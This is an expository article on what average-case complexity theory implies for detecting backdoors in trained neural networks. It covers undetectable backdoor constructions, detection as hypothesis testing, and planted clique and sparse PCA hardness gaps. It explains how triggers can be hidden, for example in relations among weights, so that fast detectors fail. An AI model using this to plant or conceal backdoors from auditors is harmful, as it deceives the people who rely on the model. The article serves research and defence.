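# What average-case hardness theory implies for finding hidden triggers in trained networks

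## The task: finding a hidden trigger when every weight is visible

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden mechanism that changes the model's output on inputs carrying a trigger and leaves it almost unchanged on all others. The trigger can be a whole input, such as an odd phrase, or a small change that the backdoor's owner can make to any input. Most of these models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers used in that arithmetic are called weights, and training adjusts them until the network produces the right outputs. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight. However, there is evidence from average-case complexity, the branch of theoretical computer science that studies how hard problems are on random inputs, that reading every weight is sometimes not enough to find a backdoor or even to learn that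 one exists.

### A loan classifier with a secret

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual example. A bank hires an outside company to train a classifier that decides whether to approve a loan based on the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The company delivers an accurate classifier, but it contains a mechanism that approves any application whose minor digits follow a secret pattern. The company can then sell the pattern, and a buyer can get a loan approved by changing a few digits on the form.

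The bank will test the classifier on past applications that it kept out of training. As an invented example, suppose the pattern fixes six digits scattered over the form and the bank tests 10,000 applications. About one innocent application in a million matches by accident, so the test has roughly a 1% chance of including a match. Even then, the bank would see only one odd approval among 10,000 decisions. Longer patterns make an accidental match practically impossible. In a warm-up construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, a given input sets off the mechanism by chance with probability 2⁻ⁿ, where n might be 2,048.

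Checking how the company trained the model could also help find a trigger, but buyers often can't do that. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report on TrojAI, a multi-year programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get theirs from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the training data.

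A black-box detector can only submit inputs and read outputs. A white-box detector sees every weight and the architecture, which is how the layers fit together. Since a white-box detector can also run the model, it can do anything a black-box detector can. A proof that white-box detection is infeasible therefore covers black-box detection too, but a proof that black-box detection is infeasible doesn't rule out white-box detection. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes a backdoor that no amount of querying reveals, but that may be obvious to anyone who opens the model and notices an extra module.

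### Four jobs that share a name

"Backdoor detection" covers at least four jobs, and a proof that one of them is infeasible can leave another wide open.

Deciding from its weights whether a model is backdoored is a yes-or-no problem, separate from recovering the trigger. A working trigger is good evidence that someone tampered with the model, but it is not conclusive, because Reese and colleagues found that models also develop "natural" trojans, shortcuts learned from the training data that an attacker could exploit although nobody planted them. Detecting a backdoor also doesn't necessarily reveal its trigger. In the bolted-on example above, an inspector may see that something is wrong and still have no feasible way to work out which inputs activate the backdoor. TrojAI's two main families of detector divide along similar lines. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters,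 while trigger inversion searches for an input that behaves like a trigger and infers a backdoor if it finds one. Inversion did better as models grew.

Flagging a triggered input as it arrives is a different task, because the defender has the suspicious input as well as the model. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), acknowledges that detection may be impossible until the system meets its trigger, which is when this defender acts. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) formalizes this task as defendability, which is whether a defender who is given the function can tell a randomly chosen trigger from an ordinary input.

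Certifying that no trigger exists is the most demanding task, since the certificate has to hold for every possible input. Goldwasser and colleagues explain why undetectable backdoors are an obstacle. Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust models, so that no tiny change to an input ever flips the output, and an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in such models. A fast certifier that passed the honest models and failed the backdoored ones would be a detector, which contradicts undetectability. A fast certifier that never passes a backdoored model must therefore fail nearly every honest one too.

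### Deciding as a test between two distributions

Most of the hardness theorems concern the yes-or-no task of deciding whether a model contains a planted trigger. A file of weights is fixed, but the process that produced it is random, because honest training starts from random weights and an attacker picks the secret at random. The null distribution is the distribution of the weights when nobody has planted a trigger, and the planted distribution is their distribution when someone has. A referee tosses a coin to choose between the two distributions, draws a model from the chosen one, and gives the whole model to the detector, which raises an alarm or stays silent. The detector can raise a false alarm on a null model (type I error) or stay silent on a planted one (type II error), the standard statistical terms used in *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (Kunisky, Wein and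 Bandeira, 2019).

The distinguishing advantage puts both errors into one number:

advantage = Pr(alarm, given a planted model) − Pr(alarm, given a null model)

A scanner that flags 30 per cent of backdoored models and 10 per cent of clean ones has an advantage of 0.2. A scanner that flags every model catches every backdoor but has an advantage of 0. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) use an equivalent formula in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*: twice the chance of guessing the coin correctly, minus one. When they ran three existing detectors against their own attack, the mean advantage was 0.12, equivalent to guessing correctly 56 times in 100.

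The largest advantage any detector can have is the total variation distance between the null and planted distributions. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, define this distance as half the total absolute difference between the two densities. Suppose a model has one weight, which equals −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 under the null distribution and 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35 under the planted one. The distance is then ½(0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10) = 0.20. A detector that alarms only at 1 has an advantage of 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10. A detector that alarms at either non-zero value has an advantage of 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, and no detector can do better, because this one alarms on exactly the values that planting makes more likely.

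Slight biases in individual weights add up. If the toy model has a hundred independent weights of this kind, a detector that raises an alarm when more than 60 are non-zero has an advantage of about 0.96. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore cannot leave even a slight bias in every weight, and has to hide the secret in relations among weights.

In some cases the distance between honest and backdoored models is so small that no test succeeds, however long it runs. Bogdanov and colleagues prove this for certain networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m. The distance shrinks roughly as √(m/n). Their backdoor is unusual in that it lets its owner find very different inputs with nearly identical outputs.

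More commonly, the distance is large and the obstacle is time. Suppose, in another invented case, that the weights are signs, +1 or −1, in 500 rows of 1,000. Under the null, every sign is a fair coin toss. The attacker secretly picks ten columns and makes the product of their signs +1 in 90 per cent of rows instead of half. Any set of columns that misses even one of the ten still looks exactly like coin tosses. A detector with access to all the weights could try every set of ten columns, and the right set would stand out because its product is +1 in about 450 rows, where chance gives about 250. But there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets, and checking a billion a second would take about eight million years. Faster searches are known, but they also slow down steeply as the secret set grows.

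### What counts as fast

Complexity theorists call a test fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n. At n = 1,000, n³ is a billion, while 2ⁿ has 302 digits. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time test, including tests that toss coins, has only a negligible advantage in telling them apart, one that eventually drops below 1/n, 1/n², and every other inverse power of n. Goldwasser and colleagues require this of their backdoors. Choudhary and colleagues require only that the advantage tend to zero as the network's layers widen, which is weaker. The difference matters somewhat in practice, because an advantage of 0.01 is useless for judging one model but could add up over tens of thousands of models from the same dishonest supplier, much as it did over the hundred toy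 weights. Both standards describe what happens as n grows, so neither determines how long an attack on one particular network would take.

No one can yet prove outright that all fast tests fail. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, points out that such a proof would settle P versus NP, the open problem of whether every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The arguments are therefore relative, and their main tool is the reduction, a fast procedure that turns instances of one problem into instances of another. For detection problems, *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure* (2018) requires a polynomial-time map whose output is close in total variation to the target problem's null distribution when the input is null, and to its planted distribution when the input is planted.

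Suppose a detector has an advantage of 0.50 on network weights, and the map misses each target distribution by at most 0.01. Running the map and then the detector solves the original problem with an advantage of at least 0.48. So nobody has a fast detector for the weights if the original problem can't be solved quickly. For this argument to work, the reduction has to start from the problem that people already believe to be hard. Two common choices are planted clique (spotting a fully connected group of vertices hidden in a random graph) and sparse PCA (spotting extra variance along a hidden direction with few non-zero coordinates).

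### Hard somewhere, or hard almost everywhere

A problem is hard in the worst case if every fast algorithm fails on some instance. It is hard on average if every fast algorithm fails on a noticeable share of random instances. Average-case hardness is much more useful to someone hiding a trigger, but it is defined only for a given distribution of instances. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) therefore treats a problem and a distribution over its inputs as a single object.

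A problem can be hard in the worst case but easy on average. Finding the largest clique in an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, yet, as Wein notes, fast algorithms find a planted clique in a random graph when the clique is big enough. A similar worst-case result about triggers would not worry a defender much. It would mean that for each scanner, some network defeats it, perhaps one that no attacker knows how to build, and a scanner that catches 99 per cent of real backdoors is still well worth running. An attacker needs the trigger to be hard to find in the particular model they release, with a secret drawn at random and weights that look random. That requires a strong form of average-case hardness, in which fast tests do barely better than guessing over the whole distribution.

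Cryptography has the same need, since a code that is hard to break for only a few keys leaves most users unprotected. No one knows how to derive average-case hardness from P ≠ NP, and Bogdanov and Trevisan review results showing that certain natural proof strategies cannot do it. Some lattice problems, which concern regular grids of points in many dimensions, are a partial exception because their worst-case hardness carries over to random instances. One of Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors relies on this.

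### Why the pair of distributions matters

Advantage, distance and indistinguishability are all defined for two distributions, so a hardness result always applies to a specific pair. For small networks that keep their random starting weights, the training recipe directly gives the null distribution, which is the distribution of clean models. Training a deep network changes the weights throughout, and nobody can write down the resulting null distribution; *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) lists doing so as an open problem. Proving a theorem about deep networks therefore requires choosing a reference distribution of clean models to stand in for the unknown one.

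Choudhary and colleagues, who work with pretrained image classifiers, take one honest classifier and add calibrated random noise to some of its weights. They show that the noisy copies assign the same labels as the original, provided the original classifies decisively enough. They argue that any sound detector must therefore pass the copies, whether or not ordinary training would ever produce them. That argument is fair for detectors that judge a model by what it computes. But a cruder detector could flag any model whose weights contain this kind of noise. It would flag reference models and backdoored models alike, so its advantage in distinguishing them would be zero, as the theorem requires. If honest suppliers never publish noisy weights and the noise is recognisable, the same detector would still catch the attack with hardly any false alarms.

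Judging whether a hardness result rules out a given detector therefore means answering several questions in order. The first is whether there is a planted problem in which slow tests succeed and fast ones appear to fail, and at what signal strengths. The second is how to calculate a lower bound for that problem, and how strong the bound is as evidence. The third is whether the bound carries over to a network's weights, and against which null distribution. The fourth is which job the detector does, because a theorem about deciding whether a trigger is present may not apply to recovering the trigger or flagging it at run time. The last is how the theory applies to deep trained networks, which fit its assumptions least well, and how real detectors perform in tests.

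## Two problems with a gap: planted clique and sparse PCA

A planted problem has a statistical-computational gap if, over some range of signal strengths, a slow test detects the planted structure but no known fast test does. Planted clique and sparse PCA are the two standard examples. Planted clique is simpler because its data are just a graph. In sparse PCA, the data are a table of Gaussian numbers, which is closer to a layer of random starting weights.

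### Planted clique

In the planted clique problem, a detector sees a whole graph and has to decide whether someone planted a clique in it. A clique is a set of vertices with an edge between every pair. Under the null distribution, the graph has n vertices, and a separate fair coin toss determines whether each pair has an edge. For the planted distribution, we draw a graph in the same way, then pick k vertices at random and add every missing edge among them, so that they form a clique.

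A random graph contains cliques even when none is planted, and their size limits what any test can detect. A given set of k vertices is a clique with probability 2^(−k(k−1)/2), because all k(k−1)/2 coins have to land heads, and there are roughly nᵏ/k! such sets. The expected number of k-cliques is the product of the two, which is enormous for moderate k but falls below 1 when k gets close to 2 log₂ n. For a million vertices, 2 log₂ n is about 40. This is only the leading term, and the exact product falls below 1 a little earlier. A typical graph of this size has around 130 cliques of 33 vertices, but fewer than one graph in 2,000 has a clique of 34.

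An exhaustive test checks every set of slightly more than 2 log₂ n vertices and reports a planted clique if any of these sets is a clique. False positives are rare because cliques that occur by chance are usually smaller than this. Any larger planted clique contains such a set, so the test always detects it. Wein notes that no test, however slow, can detect a planted clique of fewer than about 2 log₂ n vertices.

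The search is slow because there are so many sets to check. There are at most nˢ sets of s vertices, so with s around 2 log₂ n the search takes about n to the power log n steps, up to a constant in the exponent. The exponent grows with n, so the running time grows faster than any polynomial. A graph on a million vertices has about 10¹⁹² sets of 40 vertices. Building cliques one vertex at a time and dropping the dead ends saves much of this work, but the graph still contains about 10⁴⁴ natural cliques of 20 vertices.

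### Fast tests near the square root of n

The crudest fast test counts edges. A random graph on a million vertices has about 250 billion edges, with a standard deviation of about 354,000. Planting a clique of k vertices adds roughly k²/4 edges, since about half the pairs already had one. A clique of 2,000 vertices adds a million edges, which gives the test an advantage of about 0.84. A clique of 1,000 vertices adds 250,000 edges, and the advantage drops to 0.28. At 100 vertices the advantage is 0.003. The extra edges grow as k² while the noise grows as n, so the test starts to work when k is around √n. Choi, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems*, study a version in which every pair of vertices carries a Gaussian weight. They find a gap there too, and averaging the weights or checking the largest one works down to the gap's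 upper boundary.

The number of edges at each vertex (its degree) can also show which vertices belong to the clique. In the million-vertex graph, a typical degree is 500,000, give or take 500, and belonging to the clique adds about k/2. But among a million vertices, the highest degree outside the clique will be about 2,400 above average by chance. The clique's members therefore stand out only when k is at least a constant multiple of √(n log n), which here means several thousand.

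The largest eigenvalue is a better test. Write the graph as a symmetric matrix with +1 for an edge and −1 for a missing edge. The largest eigenvalue is the most that the matrix stretches any direction, and for random signs it is about 2√n, or 2,000 here. A planted clique is a block of +1s, which on its own would have eigenvalue k. A clique can raise the largest eigenvalue even when k is below 2,000, because the block and the noise reinforce each other. If k = c√n with c above 1, the largest eigenvalue is about (c + 1/c)√n. *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2019) gives this formula for Gaussian noise, and random signs behave the same way. A clique of 1,500 vertices therefore raises the largest eigenvalue from about 2,000 to about 2,167. If c is 1 or less, it stays at about 2,000 and the test can't detect the clique.

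So for a million vertices, the gap runs from a clique size of about 40 to about 1,000. The planted clique conjecture is that efficient algorithms cannot close this gap: if k is at most n^(1/2−ε) for some fixed ε > 0, the advantage of every polynomial-time test tends to zero as n grows. The conjecture is unproven, but no known algorithm contradicts it.

### Smaller cliques at the square-root scale

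A detector can lower the constant in front of √n by guessing. It guesses two members of the clique and keeps only the vertices with edges to both. The rest of the clique survives, along with about a quarter of the vertices outside it. This shrinks the graph from a million vertices to about 250,000, whose square root is 500, so a clique of 500 is now as easy to detect as a clique of 1,000 was before. A random pair of vertices lies inside a 500-vertex clique about once in four million tries, so the detector repeats the test about that many times.

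Each extra guessed vertex lowers the detectable clique size by a factor of √2 and multiplies the running time by about √n. The running time stays polynomial for any fixed number of guesses, but detecting a clique of size n^0.49 takes a number of guesses that grows with log n, so the running time is again n raised to a multiple of log n.

*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) gives a better tradeoff between clique size and running time. The smallest cliques that earlier algorithms could find in roughly n² steps had about 0.61√n vertices, or 607 in a graph of a million vertices. The new algorithm finds cliques of 0.332√n vertices, or 332 in a graph of a million, in about n^2.37 steps, which is the time needed to multiply two n × n matrices by the fastest known method. Earlier methods needed about n³ steps for cliques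 of that size. For cliques of about 0.107√n vertices, the exponent falls from 4.5 to 3.72.

The algorithm counts small patterns with signs. It again scores each edge +1 and each missing edge −1, lays a small pattern such as a tree over the graph, and multiplies the scores along the pattern's edges. In a random graph these products average zero, but inside a clique every one of them is +1. Summing over all positions of all trees of a suitable size recovers the old 0.61√n, and allowing a richer family of patterns gives 0.332√n, which improves the constant but not the √n scale. Kunisky and Mao also show that still richer families would detect cliques far below √n if anyone could compute the sums, so the obstacle is computing the statistic rather than finding one that works.

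### Sparse PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which data vary most. In the detection problem, the data are t samples, each a list of d numbers. Under the null distribution, all the numbers are independent standard Gaussians, so the variance is 1 in every direction. Under the planted distribution, there is a secret direction v with only k non-zero coordinates, each equal to 1/√k or −1/√k. The variance is 1 + θ along v and still 1 in every direction perpendicular to v, so the covariance matrix changes from I to I + θvvᵀ. The number θ is called the spike strength, and the question is how large it must be for a test to distinguish the two distributions.

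An exhaustive test takes every set of k coordinates and computes the largest sample variance along any direction that uses only those coordinates. Along one fixed direction, the sample variance differs from 1 by about √(2/t) through chance. Taking the maximum over roughly dᵏ sets inflates this by a factor of about √(k log d), where log is now the natural logarithm. The spike therefore shows once θ exceeds a constant times

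√(k log d / t).

*Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (Berthet and Rigollet, 2013) proves that this test works at that level and that, when k is somewhat below √d, no test, however slow, works far below it.

Diagonal thresholding is a fast alternative that looks at one coordinate at a time. The spike raises the variance of each of its k coordinates from 1 to 1 + θ/k, because each carries a k-th of the squared length of v. The largest chance deviation among d coordinates is about √(log d / t), so θ/k has to exceed that, which puts the threshold at a constant times

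k √(log d / t).

Berthet and Rigollet prove the same threshold for a semidefinite relaxation, a convex optimisation problem that replaces the set of sparse directions with a larger set of matrices that is easier to search.

Ordinary PCA ignores sparsity and takes the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix. Under the null, this eigenvalue is close to (1 + √(d/t))². Ding and colleagues state a sharp transition in which a spike of strength θ changes the eigenvalue only if θ exceeds √(d/t), and then moves it to (1 + θ)(1 + d/(tθ)). When d = t, the null value is 4. A spike with θ = 1.5 raises it to about 4.17, but a spike with θ = 0.9 leaves it at 4.

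With d = t = 4,096, leaving out the constant factors, the three thresholds are:

| Non-zero coordinates k | Exhaustive search | Diagonal thresholding | Ordinary PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 64 | 0.36 | 2.88 | 1 |
| 256 | 0.72 | 11.5 | 1 |

For k = 16, the gap runs from about 0.18 to 0.72, and the exhaustive test must check about 3 × 10⁴⁴ sets of coordinates. For k = 64, diagonal thresholding needs a spike of 2.88, so ordinary PCA is the better fast test and the gap runs from 0.36 to 1. The two fast tests need the same spike at k = √(d / log d), about 22 in this example. The gap is widest there, with the fast tests needing a spike almost 5 times as large as the slow test does, and it narrows as the spike becomes less sparse. If all the coordinates of v are ±1/√d, no test, fast or slow, beats ordinary PCA, so the gap exists only because a slow test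 can use sparsity in a way that no known fast test can.

The formulas leave out constants that matter at this size, so they are reliable about how the thresholds grow but much less reliable about any one case. With k = 16 and θ = 0.72, each spiked coordinate has a variance of 1.045, about two standard errors above 1, while the largest sample variance among the unspiked coordinates is typically about three and a half standard errors above 1. By a rough calculation, an alarm on the largest sample variance has an advantage of about 0.35 at θ = 0.72 and about 0.75 at θ = 1. The constants in the proofs are much looser. Berthet and Rigollet guarantee error rates of 5 per cent for the exhaustive test only when θ exceeds about 3.2 in this example, but their theorem assumes that θ is below 1, so it doesn't cover the example.

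Diagonal thresholding also depends heavily on the null distribution. If honest data already have unequal variances, a large diagonal entry doesn't indicate a spike, as Iakovidis and Pensia (2026) point out in *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation*. The semidefinite method can handle general covariances, but they say existing solvers take at least d⁴ steps, about 3 × 10¹⁴ for d = 4,096. *Combinatorial Sparse PCA Beyond the Spiked Identity Model* (2026) gives a method that takes roughly d² steps when the covariance's leading direction is sparse. The method starts from each coordinate in turn, repeatedly multiplies by the covariance matrix, and keeps only the largest entries each time. Iakovidis and Pensia show that this can fail when contaminated samples create a dominant dense direction, and they give a different method that also takes about d² steps for very sparse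 spikes. Both advances make fast tests quicker and more widely usable, but neither lets a fast test detect a spike far below k √(log d / t).

### Turning a clique into a spike

A reduction from planted clique to sparse PCA ties the two gaps together: a fast test for weak spikes would also detect small cliques.

Berthet and Rigollet gave the first such reduction for general sparse PCA tests. It starts with a graph on N vertices that may contain a planted clique of K vertices.

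1. Pick t vertices at random to act as samples and a separate, larger group to act as coordinates. Keep only the edges between the two groups, and write them as a table with a column for each sample, +1 for an edge and −1 for a missing edge.
2. Add rows of random signs until the table has d rows, then shuffle the rows and columns.
3. Multiply each column by a random sign of its own.

If the graph has no planted clique, every entry is a fair coin toss and the variance is 1 along every direction. If it has one, each column from a clique vertex has the same sign in every row from a clique vertex. Let v be the vector with value 1/√k on k of those rows and 0 elsewhere. The squared component along v is k for a column from a clique vertex and averages 1 for other columns. About a fraction K/N of the columns come from clique vertices, so the variance along v is 1 + (k − 1)K/N. With k = 100 and one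 such column in a thousand, the variance is 1.099, a spike of about 0.1.

Let K be just below √N, where cliques are hard to detect if the conjecture holds, and let t be a fixed fraction of N. The spike strength is then close to k/√t, which is the diagonal threshold without its logarithmic factor. A polynomial-time test that worked at strengths smaller than this by a factor of some power of k would therefore refute the planted clique conjecture.

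The reduction is inexact in two ways. First, the columns are not quite independent, because picking one clique vertex leaves fewer for the next pick. Keeping t to a small fraction of N makes this error small and changes θ by only a constant factor. The second and more serious problem is that the samples are not Gaussian. Every entry is +1 or −1, and the extra variance comes from a few perfectly aligned columns, whereas a Gaussian spike slightly stretches all of them. Berthet and Rigollet therefore prove hardness for tests that have to work on every distribution whose sample variances fluctuate about as much as Gaussian ones do. Their theorem does not rule out a fast test that relies on exactly Gaussian data, and the data are exactly Gaussian if the null distribution is a set of Gaussian starting weights.

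Later reductions produced Gaussian samples but weakened the signal. *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure*, for example, mixes the columns with a random rotation and reaches only spikes of strength about k²/t. With k = 16 and t = 4,096, that is 0.06, below the 0.18 that even exhaustive search needs. The bound is uninformative at these values because it rules out fast tests only for spikes that exhaustive search would also miss.

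Brennan and Bresler (2019), in *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA*, explain how the signal is lost. A clique is a block in the graph's matrix, with structure along both the rows and the columns. A table of samples has structure only along the coordinates, because the samples are independent, so turning columns directly into samples loses half the structure. The loss shows up in the total squared size of the signal, which is about k² for a clique of k vertices and about tθ for a spike spread over t samples. A reduction that preserves this size therefore gives θ ≈ k²/t. In the sample covariance matrix, which has structure along both axes, the spike's squared size relative to the noise is about tθ². Setting that equal to k² gives θ ≈ k/√t, the level that fast tests reach, up to a logarithmic factor.

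Their reduction therefore builds the covariance matrix first, then generates samples from it by multiplying its square root by a random rotation. A spike increases the diagonal entries of the covariance matrix, but a graph has no edges from a vertex to itself, and the clique's vertices are unknown. Brennan and Bresler solve this by adding suitable random diagonal entries and hiding the matrix inside a larger one. The entries of a covariance matrix also depend on one another, and the reduction can reproduce this dependence only when the number of samples is much larger than the cube of the number of coordinates involved.

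This restricts their main theorem to very sparse spikes. Under the usual planted clique conjecture, it covers k up to about t^(1/6), which is only 4 for t = 4,096. A second reduction reaches k up to about √t, but for a slightly looser problem in which the number of non-zero coordinates and the spike strength can vary a little. In return, the main theorem needs only a much weaker assumption. If a fast algorithm could detect cliques well below √N, so that they were hard to detect only up to N^α for some small α, sparse PCA with k below about t^(α/3) would still be hard up to the spike strength at which the known fast tests work. A better clique algorithm would therefore not necessarily close the sparse PCA gap.

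### Trading time for signal inside the gap

Between diagonal thresholding, which looks at one coordinate at a time, and exhaustive search, which looks at k, there is a whole range of tests. Ding and colleagues analyse a test that guesses ℓ of the spike's coordinates together with their signs, and takes the largest sample variance over all such guesses. A correct guess captures a share ℓ/k of the spike, so the variance along it is 1 + θℓ/k. The noise in the maximum is about √(ℓ log d / t). The spike therefore shows when θ exceeds a constant times

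(k/√ℓ) √(log d / t).

Setting ℓ = 1 gives the diagonal threshold, and ℓ = k gives the exhaustive one. With d = t = 4,096 and k = 16, again without constants, and supposing that a computer checks a billion guesses a second:

| Coordinates guessed ℓ | Spike needed | Guesses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 4,096 | microseconds |
| 2 | 0.51 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 0.02 seconds |
| 4 | 0.36 | 9 × 10¹³ | about a day |
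| 8 | 0.25 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 8 billion years |
| 16 | 0.18 | 10⁴⁹ | 3 × 10³² years |

For any fixed ℓ the running time is polynomial, so polynomial-time tests can work with a signal weaker by any constant factor. *Sparse PCA Beyond Covariance Thresholding* (2023) shows a similar result for finding the spike, rather than just detecting it. When k is at most about √d and there are at least about as many samples as dimensions, a polynomial-time algorithm works with a hundredth of the signal that a standard fast method needs. The polynomial's exponent grows as the signal gets weaker, so a polynomial-time algorithm can still be useless in practice.

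Gaining more than a constant factor takes much more computation. Detecting a spike that is weaker by some power of d requires ℓ to grow as a power of d, and the running time becomes exponential in that power. Such algorithms are subexponential, meaning slower than any polynomial but much faster than trying every possible spike. If k = d^0.6 and θ is a constant slightly too small for ordinary PCA, the running time is roughly exp(d^0.2), compared with exp(d^0.6) for exhaustive search. Choo and d'Orsi (2021), in *The Complexity of Sparse Tensor PCA*, find the same tradeoff when the data are a spike matrix plus noise instead of samples, and extend it to arrays with more than two indices. Both papers, theirs and that of Ding and colleagues, give evidence from low-degree polynomials that no algorithm achieves a substantially better tradeoff.

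Planted clique is different in this respect because exhaustive search takes only n raised to a multiple of log n steps, even at the bottom of the gap. Hiding a secret in a planted clique can never force a detector to take more steps than that, whereas a sparse spike can force it to take exponentially more if the spike is weak enough. In the example, a spike of 0.6 with k = 16 is below the diagonal threshold, but a search over pairs of coordinates could detect it in a fraction of a second.

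## How to compute a low-degree lower bound

Much of the evidence that no fast test closes these gaps comes from one kind of calculation. Nobody can prove much about all fast tests at once, so researchers replace them with polynomials of limited degree in the data and calculate how well the best one could do.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio L(Y) is the probability of the data Y under the planted distribution divided by its probability under the null. If running time doesn't matter, the best test is to raise an alarm whenever L is large, because this catches the most planted cases among tests with the same rate of false alarms. For the toy weight from earlier, L is 0.35/0.25 = 1.4 at −1 and 1, and 0.30/0.50 = 0.6 at 0. Raising an alarm when L is above 1 therefore means raising it at non-zero values, which was the best detector there.

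In most planted problems, L is too slow to compute. *A Tutorial on the Method of Orthogonal Polynomials for Random Graphs* (Mao, 2025) shows that for planted clique, L is the number of k-cliques in the graph divided by the number expected by chance. Counting those cliques means doing the exhaustive search that a fast test has to avoid.

To bring in computation, it helps to score a test by averages instead of error rates. Let f be any function of the data, and consider the ratio

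(average of f over planted data) / √(average of f² over null data).

A good f is large on planted data and small on null data. The planted average of f equals the null average of L × f, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no f can do better than L itself. The best ratio is the norm of L, ‖L‖, which is the square root of the null average of L². For the toy weight, ‖L‖² = 0.25 × 1.96 + 0.50 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 1.96 = 1.16.

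### Limiting the degree

If we allow only polynomials of degree at most D in the entries of the data, the same argument works with L replaced by its projection L^≤D, the polynomial of degree at most D that is closest to L in mean square under the null. The low-degree advantage is the norm of this projection, ‖L^≤D‖. Unlike the distinguishing advantage, it has no upper limit and is always at least 1, because the constant polynomial f = 1 attains the value 1.

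We can call ‖L^≤D‖² − 1 the excess. It is the square of the largest shift in average, measured in null standard deviations, that planting causes in any polynomial of degree at most D. For a hundred independent toy weights, the excess at degree 1 is zero because each weight averages zero under both distributions. Degree-2 polynomials can also include the squares of the weights. The sum of these squares is the number of non-zero weights, which planting raises from 50 to 70 on average, with a null standard deviation of 5. This is a shift of 4 standard deviations, so the excess at degree 2 is 16.

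A polynomial strongly separates the two distributions if the gap between its averages grows without limit compared with its standard deviation under each of them. If we shift and rescale such a polynomial to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the null, its planted average must tend to infinity. But that average can't exceed the square root of the excess, so if the excess stays bounded as n grows, no polynomial of that degree separates strongly. If the excess tends to zero, the gap also tends to zero relative to the standard deviation, and in Mao's terminology no polynomial of that degree separates even weakly.

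A bounded excess does not rule out a test with a modest distinguishing advantage. For a clique of 1,000 vertices in a graph of a million, counting edges has an excess of 0.5 and an advantage of 0.28.

But a large excess doesn't prove that detection is easy. Kunisky and colleagues warn that a rare event under the planted distribution can make the norm very large. Suppose an attacker joins every pair of vertices in a million-vertex random graph one time in 1,000, and otherwise leaves the graph unchanged. The average number of edges rises by 250 million, or about 707 standard deviations, so the excess is at least 500,000 at degree 1. Yet the best test has a distinguishing advantage of only 0.001. The usual remedy is to remove the rare event from the planted distribution and recalculate.

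### The planted clique calculation

The calculation has four steps.

1. Find a set of polynomials that are orthonormal under the null, meaning that each has mean square 1 and any two are uncorrelated.
2. Work out the average of each one under the planted distribution.
3. Square these averages and add them up over all non-constant polynomials of degree at most D. The total is the excess.
4. Find the signal strengths at which the total stays bounded as n grows.

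For a random graph, each edge gets a score of +1 and each missing edge gets −1. Each polynomial is the product of these scores over a set of vertex pairs, which forms a small graph, or pattern, on the data's vertices. Every product has square 1. Two different products are uncorrelated under the null because at least one vertex pair appears in only one of them, and that pair's score is an independent fair coin flip with mean zero.

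Under the planted distribution, a product equals 1 if all v of the pattern's vertices lie in the clique. Otherwise at least one of its pairs is still a fair coin flip, so the product averages zero. Its overall average is therefore the probability that all v vertices lie in the clique, which is about (k/n)ᵛ and never more. Squaring this gives a contribution of about (k/n)²ᵛ, which depends on the number of vertices but not the number of edges.

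There are about n²/2 single edges, each with two vertices, so together they contribute

(n²/2) × (k/n)⁴ = k⁴ / (2n²).

For a million vertices, this is 0.00005 at k = 100, 0.5 at k = 1,000 and 40 at k = 3,000. It passes 1 when k is a little above √n, the scale at which the fast tests start to work.

Other patterns give the same answer. A pattern with v vertices fits into the graph in about nᵛ ways, divided by its number of symmetries (the relabellings that leave it unchanged). All its copies together contribute (k²/n)ᵛ divided by the number of symmetries, so everything depends on whether k² is larger or smaller than n:

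| Pattern | Vertices | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single edge | 2 | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Path of two edges | 3 | 0.0000005 | 0.5 | 360 |
| Triangle | 3 | 0.0000002 | 0.17 | 120 |
| Two separate edges | 4 | 0.000000001 | 0.13 | 820 |

At k = 1,000, which is exactly √n, the excess is 0.5 at degree 1, about 1.1 at degree 2 and 2.2 at degree 3, and it keeps growing as the degree increases.

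When k is much smaller than √n, each extra vertex shrinks a pattern's contribution but allows more patterns. There can be as many as 2^(v(v−1)/2) graphs on v vertices, so with no limit on the degree, the number of patterns eventually grows faster than each one's contribution shrinks. The limit prevents this because a pattern with at most D edges can't be both large and dense.

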